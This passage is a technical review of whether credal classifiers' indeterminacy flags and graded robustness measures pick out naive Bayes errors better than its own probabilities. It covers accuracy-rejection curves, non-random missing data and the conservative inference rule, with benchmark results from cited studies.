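Narrower bands would help, provided they divide the log-odds scale evenly and are applied to each data set separately. Recalibration would also help. It uses held-out cases to measure how often naive Bayes is right at each stated probability, then replaces the stated probability with that frequency. If predictions at 92% are right 70% of the time, they become 70% predictions. One can then compare flagged and unflagged instances that have the same recalibrated probability.

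Recalibration matters less if the user rejects a fixed share of the instances, such as the least certain 5%, because that requires only the order of the instances. With two classes, a recalibration that always turns a higher probability into a higher one leaves this order unchanged. Antonucci and colleagues write that a reject option needs accurate probabilities, which naive Bayes rarely provides. That is true of a cutoff chosen in advance, such as 95%. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) recommends comparing models at the same number of rejected objects, because differently calibrated models reject different numbers at a fixed confidence level.

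A reject option has to rank instances against each other, and naive Bayes could still do this badly even though it tends to rank the classes within one instance well. For example, 20 features that are near copies of each other can raise the top class's probability far more for some instances than for others, without changing which class comes first.

The most direct test would compare the flagged instances with an equal number chosen by naive Bayes's own probability. On the letter dataset, the credal classifier flags 84 of every 1,000 instances, and naive Bayes gets about 66 of those 84 wrong. The test would count the errors among the 84 instances where naive Bayes's predictions are least certain. If there are 66 or more, the flag is no better than the probability at picking out errors when each sets aside 84 instances per 1,000.

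With more than two classes, the top probability is also a weak baseline. The credal classifier compares classes in pairs, so the margin between the two most probable classes is a fairer one. Probabilities of 40.5%, 40%, 15% and 4.5% have the same maximum as 40.5%, 20%, 20% and 19.5%, but only the first set is a near tie. Testing the flag against a more accurate precise classifier would also be useful, because a user who can replace naive Bayes with a random forest may have little use for a list of the instances naive Bayes gets wrong.

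### Rejecting equal numbers of instances

Accuracy–rejection curves make this comparison at every rejection rate. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) describes producing the curve by sorting the test instances from most to least uncertain, removing the top r percent, measuring accuracy on the rest, and repeating this for different values of r. The curve should rise with r if the uncertainty score is informative, and it stays flat on average if the rejections are random.

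The area under the curve summarises it in one number, but that number depends partly on the classifier's accuracy. For a classifier with error rate e, random rejection gives an area of 1 − e, and a perfect ranking, which removes all the errors first, gives (1 − e) × (1 − ln(1 − e)). Moving from random rejection to a perfect ranking raises the area from 0.80 to 0.979 at 80% accuracy, but only from 0.95 to 0.9987 at 95%. Small differences between areas are therefore normal for accurate classifiers, and classifiers with different accuracies have different areas under random rejection.

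Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, compared credal and ordinary scores on random forests, which average the probabilities from many decision trees. They used UCI data sets, training ten trees on 70% of each and averaging the results over 100 random splits. The ordinary score was the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. For the credal score, they let each tree's prior weight vary between half and twice its usual value and took the highest entropy in the resulting set.

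The two scores for total uncertainty were "basically indistinguishable". With two classes, ranking by entropy is the same as ranking by the top probability. The highest entropy in a credal set is at its maximum exactly when the probability interval contains one half, so the credal ranking rejects all flagged instances first. If the flag picked out errors much better than the probability does, the credal curve should have risen faster at the start.

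This result may not carry over to naive Bayes. The forest's flags come from the weights of the trees. Shaker and Hüllermeier smoothed the probabilities inside each tree with the Laplace correction, so the priors for the category frequencies stayed fixed. They also judged the curves by eye. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) warns that such curves are only a coarse visual check, and finds that scores for different kinds of uncertainty produced highly correlated curves.

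Shaker and Hüllermeier found a credal advantage when they measured epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. A measure of the credal set's size did better than the usual Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty, and the lowest entropy in the set did better than the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. But two other credal measures, which they computed by subtraction, did poorly. Someone who only wants to know which predictions to reject can use total uncertainty, for which the credal set gave no advantage.

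In the 2022 study, Hüllermeier and colleagues tested eight ways of scoring credal predictions on nine two-class UCI data sets, with larger forests of 100 trees. All did well except two that were again obtained by subtraction. Even the width of the interval worked by itself, though it doesn't reflect where the interval lies. But width is related to the probability. If the trees' probabilities average 50%, their standard deviation can be as large as 0.5, but if they average 99%, it cannot exceed 0.1. Wide intervals will therefore tend to occur near 50%, where errors are common anyway. All eight scores use the credal set, so the experiment does not show whether any of them is better than a plain probability.

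The results for neural networks are similar. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took several predictions per image from the same networks and summarised their disagreement in two ways. The credal summaries used the lowest and highest probability of each class, while the ordinary ones gave every prediction equal weight. Because both used the same predictions, a difference in the area could come only from the order of rejection. The table gives the average areas over six types of model, with ten training runs for each.

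| Score | CIFAR10 (photographs) | Ship images | Tissue, familiar centres | Tissue, new centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: distance from a central prediction | 0.9823 | 0.9904 | 0.9633 | 0.9683 |
| Ordinary: mutual information | 0.9807 | 0.9887 | 0.9602 | 0.9637 |
| Credal: generalised Hartley measure | 0.9822 | 0.9903 | 0.9633 | 0.9680 |
| Credal: difference between highest and lowest entropy | 0.9764 | 0.9848 | 0.9594 | 0.9613 |

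The best credal score and the best ordinary one are practically tied, and the ordinary one ranks first in the significance tests. The choice of formula matters more than the choice between a set and an average, since the worst score in every column is also credal. With two classes, the tie arises because both scores measure the same spread. The ordinary distance adds up how far each prediction is from the median, and the Hartley measure is the gap between the highest and lowest prediction.

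The credal set did better at a different task, recognising images from an unfamiliar source. When the training data was CIFAR10, the Hartley measure was higher for a random house-number image than for a random CIFAR10 image 83.0% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the ordinary distance. This gain is modest and does not concern mistakes on familiar data. The main results show that the set adds little to other measures of disagreement, but without a plain-probability baseline they cannot show how much disagreement itself adds to a single probability.

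*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports a larger credal advantage on unfamiliar data. When instances were rejected by total uncertainty, the areas on familiar data were 97.67% for the credal model and 97.65% for an ordinary ensemble of networks, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points over five runs. On unfamiliar data, they were 97.12% and 96.61%. Both the models and their uncertainty scores differ, so the half-point gain could come from better predictions, a better order of rejection, or both.

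### The naive credal classifier against a cutoff

*Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* comes closer to the original question, because it compares the naive credal classifier with cutoffs on the probability from naive Bayes. For each of a case's labels, the classifier either makes a prediction or abstains. The cutoffs ranged from 50%, which never leads to abstention, to 95%. The paper measures the error rate on the labels where the classifier did not abstain.

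When the experimenters removed training labels or replaced them at random, the credal classifier's error rate fell much faster than the cutoff rule's as more labels were affected. Even a 95% cutoff failed to set aside many of the hard cases. When they deliberately reversed labels instead, the two methods behaved much alike. They also varied the training set from 10% to 90% of the data. The credal classifier abstained often when data were scarce and approached ordinary naive Bayes as the data grew, while the cutoff rules hardly changed. A rule from Nguyen and colleagues that applies a fixed penalty to each abstention did about as well as a simple cutoff, because it reduces to a cutoff when the penalty per label is constant.

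In one series with a different classifier, linear discriminant analysis, the cutoff rules even abstained more often as the training set grew, whereas a warning about scarce data should become less frequent. This is good evidence that the credal classifier responds to a shortage of data in a way that a fixed cutoff does not.

This comparison is weaker evidence that the flag is better at finding errors. The two methods did not abstain equally often, and the credal classifier abstained most where its advantage was greatest. Any sensible method makes fewer errors on the instances it answers if it abstains more often, and a user with a small training set could make the precise classifier abstain more by raising its probability cutoff.

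The naive Bayes probabilities in this comparison also came from raw frequencies, without Laplace smoothing. In the earlier example with three features, where class 1 has a zero count, raw frequencies give class 2 a probability of 100%, so no cutoff would set the instance aside. With Laplace smoothing, class 1 gets a probability of 92.6%, so a cutoff at 95% would set the instance aside. A fairer comparison would use a smoothed naive Bayes that abstains as often as the credal classifier at each training set size.

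## What happens to the flag when data are missing?

Missing values give a credal classifier a second reason to flag an instance. If nothing is known about how they went missing, the classifier must consider every value they could have had, and a class that wins with some of these values may lose with others. On the 18 benchmark data sets of Corani and Zaffalon, considering every possible value raised the share of flagged instances from 9% to 67%, and naive Bayes classified about three quarters of the flagged instances correctly. But when they deleted values from a data set of congressional votes in a deliberately misleading way, the classifier that considered every possible value flagged nearly all of naive Bayes's errors, while a credal classifier that ignored how the values went missing flagged none of them.

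### When a classifier can ignore missing values

If an instance lacks a feature, naive Bayes leaves that feature's factor out of the product, and in training it counts only the cases that have a value for the feature. This is safe if the values are missing at random (MAR), meaning that, given the recorded data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. A blood result that is missing because someone dropped the tube meets this condition.

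In many medical records, values are not missing at random. Zaffalon (2005), in *Conservative Rules for Predictive Inference with Incomplete Data*, points out that patients tend to report the symptoms they have rather than the ones they lack, and that doctors order only some of the possible tests, based on their own views and the costs. One could often guess which disease a doctor suspected from the list of tests alone.

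*Robust Outcome Prediction for Intensive-Care Patients* (Ramoni, Sebastiani and Dybowski, 2001) describes a similar pattern in intensive care, where staff may not record a measurement they assume is normal. Patients with complete records die more often, which fits this explanation. Ramoni and colleagues still count such omissions as missing at random if the doctor inferred normality from other observations, but that holds only if those observations are in the database. If the doctor relied on the patient's colour and nobody recorded it, the missing measurement itself carries information that the classifier does not use.

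One generally can't tell from the data whether the assumption holds, because checking whether high readings go missing more often than low ones would require the missing readings.

### A class must win under every completion

Zaffalon's alternative, the conservative inference rule, makes almost no assumption about how values went missing. One class dominates another only if it is more probable under every prior in the credal set and every way of filling in the missing values. If the user declares some features to be missing at random, the rule ignores their missing values. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2009) later treated the problem more generally.

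NCC2 applies this rule to both the training set and the instance being classified, whereas the original naive credal classifier ignored any values missing from that instance.

Even a small training set can have an enormous number of completions, but the classifier doesn't need to try them all. To test whether class c′ dominates class c″, it assumes that none of the missing values in c′ match the instance and that all of those in c″ do. If c′ still dominates, it does so under every completion. Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, use the same shortcut without a set of priors, and their check takes about as long as ordinary naive Bayes. They wanted to know when a prediction holds under every completion, because then there is no need to clean the data by tracking down the missing values.

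Missing values and priors can also together produce a flag that neither would produce alone. Suppose two classes have ten training cases each, and the instance has three features with two possible values each. In class 1, the instance's values occur in 9, 9 and 1 cases. In class 2, each occurs in one case, and three other cases are missing all three values.

- **Missing values ignored.** Naive Bayes with the Laplace estimator gives class 1 a probability of 91%. The credal classifier with s = 1 also returns class 1 alone, because the lowest ratio of class 1 to class 2 is 4.7.
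- **Every completion, but no set of priors.** In the worst completion for class 1, all nine missing values match the instance, and the counts for class 2 rise from 1 to 4. Class 1 still wins, by 9 × 9 × 1 = 81 to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.
- **Every completion and every prior.** The lowest ratio is now (11/10)² × 81/125, or 0.78, so the classifier returns both classes.

A value missing from the instance itself can have a larger effect. To dominate another class, a class must then do so for every value the instance might have had. If one of those values never occurred with the class in the training set, the class cannot dominate any other.

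### Needless flags on the benchmark data

Corani and Zaffalon ran this cautious version of NCC2 on the benchmark data after deleting 5% of the values at random. It returned a single class for only 33.0% of the instances. Naive Bayes was right on 92.2% of these and on 74.2% of the flagged ones. This 18-percentage-point drop is about half the drop for the version that assumes MAR.

They also tested deleting values non-randomly. They split each feature's possible values into two halves, then deleted 5% of the values in the first half from the training data and 5% of those in the second half from the test data. The cautious version's determinacy was 49.4%, and naive Bayes was right on 90.4% of the unflagged instances and 71.3% of the flagged ones. Determinacy was higher than before because this process deletes only about half as many values.

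**Most of the cautious version's flags are needless, because it flags many more instances and accuracy drops less on them.** At the average rates for random deletion, it would flag 670 of 1,000 instances, and naive Bayes would get about 173 of those wrong and 497 right. Those 173 are 87% of all naive Bayes's errors, but flagging 670 instances at random would catch 67%. The version that assumes MAR would flag only 89 instances, and naive Bayes would get about half of them wrong.

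Corani and Zaffalon also looked at the instances for which the cautious version returned more classes than the other version. Naive Bayes was right on 75.1% of these, compared with 80.5% of all instances, so the extra caution did little better than chance at finding errors. The caution was also unwarranted here, because the values were missing at random.

The returned sets were not very informative either. On data sets with more than two classes, they contained on average 6.0 out of 8.8 possible classes. They included the true class 97.9% of the time, which is not surprising for sets of that size.

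Determinacy was lowest on data sets with many features. On splice, the cautious version flagged almost every instance and returned all three classes, although naive Bayes was right about 95% of the time. With 60 features and a 5% chance that each value is missing, an instance lacks three values on average, and only about one instance in twenty is complete. Features with many categories, as in the letter data set, also increase the number of completions.

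Many flags fell on high-confidence naive Bayes predictions. Under the non-random process, the cautious version flagged 34% of the instances to which naive Bayes gave a probability above 90%. Naive Bayes was right on 89% of the flagged instances and 96% of the others. This 7-point gap is much smaller than the 40-point gap for flags that come only from the priors.

### More missing values and fewer features

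Corani and Zaffalon then raised the deletion rate of the non-random process from 5% to 15% on two data sets, segment and waveform. They also tested segment with only 6 of its 19 features and waveform with only 14 of its 40. The table gives the results in percent.

| Data set | Deletion rate | Determinacy | Naive Bayes accuracy, unflagged | Naive Bayes accuracy, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| segment, all features | 5 | 54.8 | 97.7 | 84.1 |
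| segment, all features | 15 | 18.3 | 99.4 | 89.6 |
| segment, 6 features | 5 | 77.8 | 98.0 | 79.1 |
| segment, 6 features | 15 | 48.8 | 99.1 | 87.7 |
| waveform, all features | 5 | 54.3 | 89.5 | 71.7 |
| waveform, all features | 15 | 1.2 | 100 | 81.1 |
| waveform, 14 features | 5 | 65.9 | 88.2 | 70.9 |
| waveform, 14 features | 15 | 10.2 | 96.9 | 79.9 |

At the higher rate, the cautious version returned a single class for only 1.2% of the waveform instances. Naive Bayes was right on all of these, but its accuracy on the flagged instances was 81.1%, the same as on the whole test set. The flag no longer separated hard instances from easy ones because it covered nearly all of them. The additional missing values hardly affected naive Bayes, whose overall accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.1%.

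Removing features raised determinacy because fewer values could then be missing. At the 15% rate, determinacy rose from 18.3% to 48.8% on segment and from 1.2% to 10.2% on waveform, and naive Bayes became slightly more accurate. Declaring half of the remaining waveform features to be missing at random had a larger effect, raising determinacy to 58.5%. This is safe only if those features' values really are missing at random, which the data cannot confirm.

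### One missing value and five possible classes

The eucalyptus data set was already missing about 3% of its values when Corani and Zaffalon obtained it. It has 736 instances in five classes, from "none" to "best". After they reduced it to eight features, naive Bayes was right on 62.4% of all instances. The cautious version flagged 35% of the instances and was right on 60.1% of the rest. Since the two classifiers almost always agree on unflagged instances, naive Bayes must have been right on about 67% of the flagged ones. Its accuracy was therefore higher on the flagged instances than on the others, rather than lower.

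To find out why, they examined 35 test instances that naive Bayes classified correctly and for which the cautious version returned all five classes. All 35 lacked a value for "vigour", a feature with seven categories. Each class had at least one category of vigour that never occurred with it in the training set. The missing value could have been that category, so no class could dominate any other, even though the other features strongly favoured "none".

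Corani and Zaffalon then replaced each missing value with the statement that vigour was in one of the first five categories. The cautious version now returned a single, correct class for 32 of the 35 instances, and four classes, including the true one, for the other three. The class "none" had a zero count only in the seventh category, so excluding that category allowed "none" to dominate.

They chose the five categories to demonstrate the method, and give no evidence that anyone who had seen the trees could have ruled out the other two. But partial knowledge of this kind is often available. In their example, a doctor orders a second test only if the first is positive. If the first is negative, the second result is missing, but the doctor knows it would have fallen within a harmless range. Most data formats cannot record this range and store only a blank.

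### Votes deleted to mislead

The vote data set records how 435 members of the US Congress voted, and the task is to predict each member's party. Corani and Zaffalon kept three of the 16 votes. About 26% of the members voted no, yes, no and belonged to one party (party A), and another 26% voted yes, no, no and belonged to the other (party B). They deleted the first group's first two votes in the training set and the second group's first two votes in the test set.

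A record containing only the third vote, a "no", therefore always belonged to party A in the training set and to party B in the test set. Cross-validation on the training set could not reveal this change. It estimated the accuracy of naive Bayes at 88.2%, but the accuracy on the test set was 71.4%.

The credal classifier that assumes MAR flagged about 10% of the instances in cross-validation but none in the test set, where it made the same predictions as naive Bayes. The cautious version returned a single class for 55.3% of the test instances and was right on 99.2% of them. On the instances it flagged, naive Bayes was right only 37.1% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. By these figures, about 98% of naive Bayes's errors fell on flagged instances. Cross-validation had given a realistic picture of the cautious version, which returned a single class for 49.5% of the instances there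 and was right on all of them.

Zaffalon gives a still more extreme example, in which the class is 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the training data, the second feature is missing only when the first is 1 and the second is 0. Every record with a 1 and a blank therefore belongs to class 1, and a classifier can learn to predict this. If the second feature is later missing only when both features are 1, every record with a 1 and a blank belongs to class 0, and the classifier's accuracy on these records falls from 100% to 0%.

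In both examples, the damage comes from a change in how values go missing. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, review results showing that good prediction does not require MAR. For instance, fitting a separate model to each pattern of missing values works with enough data, however the values go missing, as long as the process stays the same. They call a change in the process a missingness shift. On the vote data, a separate model for records with only the third vote would learn to predict party A and be wrong on every such record in the test set.

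Zaffalon considers it unrealistic to assume the process stays the same, since doctors and hospitals order different tests. Still, one could have noticed the change in the vote data without knowing anyone's party, because the pattern "no, yes, no" accounts for about a quarter of the test set but had largely disappeared from the training set.

### Needless flags or silent failures

The vote experiment shows that ignoring missing values can be disastrous, but not that this is common, because it covers only one small data set, three features and a deletion process designed to do harm. On the 18 benchmark data sets, the non-random deletion process also changed between training and testing, but naive Bayes still classified 80.9% of the instances correctly, compared with 80.5% under random deletion.

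Ramoni and colleagues compare classifiers by weighing the loss from leaving a patient unclassified against the loss from a wrong prediction. By the same reasoning, withholding predictions on the flagged instances is worthwhile if the loss from leaving one unclassified is less than the loss from an error multiplied by the error rate among them. For the cautious version, the break-even point on the benchmark data with random deletion is 26% of the loss from an error, and on the vote data it is 63%. A user whose loss from an unclassified instance lies between the two would want the cautious version on the vote data but not on the benchmark data. Cross-validation accuracy would not help the user choose, because naive Bayes scored 88.2% on the data where it went on to fail.

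Partial knowledge of how values go missing allows a compromise. Villanueva and Mauá, in *Tractable Classification with Non-Ignorable Missing Data Using Generative Random Forests*, specify a range for the probability that each value of a feature gets recorded. They compared this approach with the fully cautious rule on models built from random forests, with values missing non-randomly from the test data. On a DNA data set, replacing the cautious rule raised determinacy from 69.1% to 91.7% but lowered accuracy on the unflagged instances from 88.9% to 83.0%. On Jester, a collection of joke ratings, determinacy rose from 2.7% to 36.6%, but the remaining flags did almost nothing to identify wrong predictions, since accuracy was 37.9% on the unflagged instances and 36.4% for a precise classifier on all instances.

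Even the fully cautious rule can be wrong without flagging the instance. It assumes that once all the feature values are known, knowing that one was missing gives no further information about the class. Zaffalon shows that without this assumption the rule could never reach a useful conclusion. Catoire and colleagues describe a case that violates the assumption. Patients with a severe brain injury may be unable to say whether they take anticoagulants, so a missing answer is a sign of injury.

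Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients take anticoagulants, and that 40 of these 200 and 80 of the other 800 have a brain injury. The answer about anticoagulant use is missing for 108 of the 120 injured patients (90%) and 44 of the 880 uninjured patients (5%). Among those who answered, 4 injured and 152 uninjured patients take the drug, while 8 injured and 684 uninjured patients do not.

If the cautious classifier uses only this feature, it returns "no injury" for every patient whose answer is missing. Even if all 108 injured patients without an answer took the drug, 112 injured patients would be on it, compared with at least 152 uninjured ones. If none of them took it, 116 injured patients would be off it, compared with at least 684 uninjured ones. "No injury" is therefore more common both on and off the drug, however the missing answers are filled in. The classifier raises no flag, although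 108 of the 152 patients with a missing answer (71%) are injured. A classifier that treated "no answer" as a third value of the feature would return "injury" for all 152 and be right about 108 of them.

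## Do newer, graded versions of the signal predict errors better?

Graded versions predict errors better when training data are scarce and corrupted, but not consistently otherwise. A graded version replaces the yes-or-no flag with a number, the smallest change to the classifier's distribution that would change its prediction. On ordinary benchmark data, this number separates right from wrong predictions about as well as naive Bayes's own probability. When researchers at Ghent University trained naive Bayes on 50 cases with many wrong feature values, the number did better than the probability on 12 of 14 data sets. Neural networks with credal outputs show no clear advantage at detecting their own errors.

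### From a flag to a robustness value

A credal classifier works with a fixed set of distributions. Robustness quantification starts from the single distribution learned by a precise classifier and surrounds it with a neighbourhood of adjustable size δ. The neighbourhood contains only the learned distribution at δ = 0 and includes more distributions as δ grows. The robustness value of a prediction is the δ at which the neighbourhood first includes a distribution under which the predicted class is no longer the single most probable one.

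Fixing δ in advance turns the robustness value back into a flag. The neighbourhood is then a credal set, and the credal classifier returns several classes for every instance whose robustness value is at most δ. If three predictions have robustness values of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30, a neighbourhood of size 0.05 flags only the first, and one of size 0.10 flags the first two.

*Robustness quantification*, the March 2025 paper that named the approach, lists as an advantage that users don't have to decide which size is correct. They can instead reject the least robust 5% or 20% of predictions, which also allows a comparison with ordinary probabilities at equal rejection rates. Li and colleagues had already used a graded signal of this kind on land-cover images.

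### Two ways to perturb naive Bayes

The global measure mixes the learned distribution p with an arbitrary other distribution, which gets a share ε of the weight. The most damaging choice puts all of that share on the instance's exact feature values together with the runner-up class. Write ĉ for the predicted class, c′ for the runner-up and f for the feature values. The prediction changes when (1 − ε) × p(ĉ, f) equals (1 − ε) × p(c′, f) + ε, so the robustness value is

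Δ / (1 + Δ), where Δ = p(ĉ, f) − p(c′, f).

These are joint probabilities of the class and the feature values, so Δ is the gap between the two classes' probabilities given the features, multiplied by the probability of that feature combination. Suppose naive Bayes gives its chosen class 95% and the other class 5% for two instances. If the first has a feature combination that occurs once in 100 cases and the second has one that occurs once in 10,000, Δ is 0.009 for the first and 0.00009 for the second. Unusual instances therefore count as fragile under the global measure even when the classifier is confident about them.

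The local measure keeps the structure of naive Bayes and perturbs each of its estimates separately, again by mixing in a share ε of something else. In the worst case, every factor of the predicted class shrinks to (1 − ε) times its value, and every factor q of a rival class rises to (1 − ε)q + ε. With x = ε/(1 − ε), the prediction changes when

p(ĉ) × p(a₁ | ĉ) × … × p(aₖ | ĉ) = (p(c) + x) × (p(a₁ | c) + x) × … × (p(aₖ | c) + x)

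for some rival class c. The right-hand side rises steadily with x, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval.

In the earlier example with two classes and three features, a single zero count caused the credal classifier to flag an instance that naive Bayes had classified with 92.6% probability. If one of the ten cases in class 1 had shown the third feature value, the flag would have disappeared, but the instance's local robustness value would have risen only from 0.154 to 0.205. The graded measure avoids the jump because it starts from smoothed estimates, none of which is zero.

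Local robustness can also distinguish predictions to which naive Bayes gives the same probability. Suppose there are two equally frequent classes and four features, and each observed value has a probability of one half under the predicted class. In one instance, three features favour neither class and the fourth favours the predicted class by 1,000 to 1. In another, each feature favours it by about 5.6 to 1, again giving combined odds of 1,000 to 1. Naive Bayes gives both predictions a probability of 99.9%, but their local robustness values are 0.14 and 0.26. The first value is lower because a prediction that depends on one extreme estimate is easier to overturn than one supported by four moderate estimates.

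The local measure loses some of the information that the naive credal classifier uses about how many training cases each class has. For a category seen n times in N cases, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives the same interval as perturbing the raw frequency n/N with ε = s/(N + s). With s = 1, ε is 9% for a class with ten training cases and 0.1% for a class with a thousand. The local measure uses the same ε for every class. Apart from the effect of smoothing, it therefore treats a frequency of 3 in 4 and a frequency of 75 in 100 alike, although the first is much less certain.

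### Artificial data with small samples and a shift

The experiment in *Robustness quantification* used artificial data with three classes and four features. The test distribution was a mixture of 70% from a distribution that satisfies the assumptions of naive Bayes and 30% from a random one. Naive Bayes was trained on 25, 50 or 100 cases. To make the training and test data differ, 0, 20% or 40% of the training distribution came from another random source. Each combination of training size and percentage had 100 training sets, and the test set always had 1,000 cases.

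Five measures of uncertainty served as baselines for the robustness measures. Two of them, one minus the top probability and the entropy, use naive Bayes's own probabilities. The other three use ten further copies of naive Bayes, each trained on a random resample of the training set. These three measures are the entropy of the copies' average prediction (total uncertainty), the average entropy of their separate predictions (aleatoric uncertainty), and the first minus the second (epistemic uncertainty).

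With 100 training cases and no shift, both kinds of measure ranked predictions by reliability about equally well. The uncertainty measures got worse with smaller samples and larger shifts, while the robustness measures still performed well until the most extreme combination of the two. The robustness measures' results also varied less from one training set to the next. The local measure did slightly better with small samples alone, and the global one did better when there was also a shift.

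The data may have suited the global measure. The features have only 72 possible combinations, and in the structured part of the distribution, one value of every feature has 85% probability within each class. The most common combinations therefore fit a class's pattern and are easy to classify, so a measure that treats rare combinations as unreliable should work well here. All the training sets were tested against the same distribution, so the experiment cannot show whether the measure would work as well elsewhere.

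### Fourteen benchmark data sets

Detavernier and De Bock moved to real data in *Robustness and uncertainty* (December 2025). They trained naive Bayes on 60% of each of 14 UCI data sets and tested it on the rest, after removing continuous features and cases with missing values. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (March 2026), they repeated the comparison with at most 3,000 cases per data set and also tested generative forests, which are random forests that model the features as well as the class.

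In a further test, they trained naive Bayes on only 50 cases and gave each feature value in the training set a 20% chance of being replaced by a wrong one. These results are averages over seven random samples.

The table gives the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, in percent, averaged over the 14 data sets. "Total uncertainty" is the version that uses ten resampled copies of the classifier.

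| Classifier and experiment | Top probability | Total uncertainty | Local robustness | Data sets where local robustness beats top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, December 2025 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 6 of 14 |
| Naive Bayes, March 2026 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 88.7 | 8 of 14 |
| Naive Bayes, March 2026, 50 corrupted training cases | 82.9 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 12 of 14 |
| Generative forests, March 2026 | 84.7 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 12 of 14 |

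On ordinary data, local robustness ranks naive Bayes's predictions no better than the top probability does. Detavernier and De Bock emphasise that it came first among eight measures on 6 of the 14 data sets, more often than any other measure, but it did much worse on some of the rest. On the heart-scan data set SPECT Heart, its area was 89.2%, compared with 94.6% for the top probability.

The results for individual data sets are not very stable. Whether local robustness or the top probability did better changed between the December and March papers on four of the 14 data sets. On German Credit Data, the area for the top probability rose from 83.4% to 87.1%, far more than the gap between the two measures in either paper. Most of these data sets have fewer than 1,100 cases, so a new random split can easily change which measure does better.

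The local measure's advantage with scarce and corrupted data is more convincing, because it appears on 12 data sets and agrees with the result on artificial data. It averages 1.3 percentage points over the top probability and 0.8 over total uncertainty. A likely reason is that naive Bayes estimates some feature probabilities very badly from 50 corrupted cases, and the local measure limits how much any one extreme estimate can contribute.

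The global measure did poorly on real data. In December it beat the top probability on only three of the 14 data sets. On SPECT Heart, entropy achieved an area of 94.6%, which even a perfect ranking could reach only if naive Bayes were right on at least 69% of the test instances. Random rejection would then give an area of at least 69%. The global measure's area was 57.4%, so it tended to reject correct predictions before wrong ones. It probably ranked the instances mainly by how common their features were, because the probability of a combination of SPECT Heart's 22 features can vary by many orders of magnitude.

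### Combining robustness with uncertainty

The two kinds of measure disagree about many instances, so Detavernier and De Bock also combined them. They ranked the test instances separately by uncertainty and by robustness, then took a weighted average of each instance's two ranks. They chose the weights that gave the largest area on the training set.

They conclude that the combination is usually the best or a close second. Combining entropy with local robustness beat both measures on 4 of the 14 data sets, matched entropy on 4, and did worse than the better of the two on 6. The average area was 88.4%, compared with 88.0% for entropy alone. Combining entropy with the weak global measure beat both on 8 data sets. Knowing that a feature combination is unusual apparently adds useful information to a probability, though it predicts errors poorly by itself.

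A small increase in the average area can still matter in practice. On the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, the combination with the global measure raised the area only from 99.68% to 99.78%. But when 10% of the instances were rejected, the combination left fewer than half as many errors among the rest as entropy did.

Choosing the weight was harder for generative forests. In the March 2026 paper, Detavernier and De Bock added a correction against overfitting, but when they combined total uncertainty with local robustness, the procedure still gave all the weight to one of the two rankings on 12 of the 14 data sets. On the lymphography data it used only the robustness ranking, although the uncertainty ranking was better on the test set. The combination beat both rankings on only two data sets.

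### Accuracy at fixed rejection rates

In September 2026, Detavernier and De Bock extended local robustness to other kinds of neighbourhood. Contamination allows a probability q to move to any value between (1 − δ)q and (1 − δ)q + δ. Total variation allows any value within δ of q, and the chi-squared version allows any value within √(δq(1 − q)) of q. The chi-squared distance is proportional to the usual sampling error of a frequency, so probabilities near 0 or 1 can move less than those near one half.

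In a generative forest, each split in a tree has weights for its two branches. The method perturbs these weights but not the distributions at the leaves. At each leaf, it computes the joint probability of the predicted class minus that of a rival class. It then works back up the tree, at each split shifting as much weight as δ allows to the branch less favourable to the predicted class. The prediction is robust if the resulting difference, averaged over all trees, stays positive for every rival.

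They tested naive Bayes and forests of 25 trees on 11 UCI data sets, with ten random repetitions and test sets of at most 500 instances. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the instances that remain after rejecting the least reliable 10%, 25% or 90%.

| Measure | Naive Bayes, 10% | 25% | 90% | Forest, 10% | 25% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, contamination | 82.1 | 85.1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 90.2 |
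| Robustness, total variation | 82.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 90.5 |
| Robustness, chi-squared | 82.2 | 85.3 | 93.1 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| Top probability | 82.2 | 85.1 | 91.6 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 81.4 |
| Total uncertainty | 82.5 | 85.4 | 92.3 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 81.9 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 91.7 |

For naive Bayes, the choice of measure hardly matters at low rejection rates. If a user rejects 100 of 1,000 instances, naive Bayes gets about 160 of the remaining 900 wrong with either the chi-squared measure or the top probability, and about 157 wrong with total uncertainty. Robustness helps more in picking out the safest predictions. On the most reliable tenth of the instances, naive Bayes is right 93.1% of the time under the chi-squared measure and 91.6% under the top probability.

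The forests' own probabilities are misleading when they are highest. On the tenth of instances where a forest is most confident, it is right only 81.4% of the time, less often than on the most confident nine tenths. This is probably because Detavernier and De Bock estimated the distributions at the ends of the branches from raw frequencies, which can give probabilities of 0 or 1 from very few cases. Robustness avoids this problem, but smoothing the frequencies might too. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's smoothed forests, which were of a different type, the credal score for total uncertainty did no better than the ordinary one.

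Detavernier and De Bock do not name a best measure, because the ranking depends on the classifier and the rejection rate. They do see a practical advantage in robustness, which requires only the original classifier, while total and epistemic uncertainty require ten additional classifiers that can take a lot of computation to train.

### A version for any classifier

The measures so far need a classifier that models the features as well as the class, which most modern classifiers do not. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, derived a measure that needs only the class probabilities. Their neighbourhood contains every distribution that changes the odds between any two events by no more than a given factor. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most probable classes, the robustness value is

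(p₁ − p₂) / p₁.

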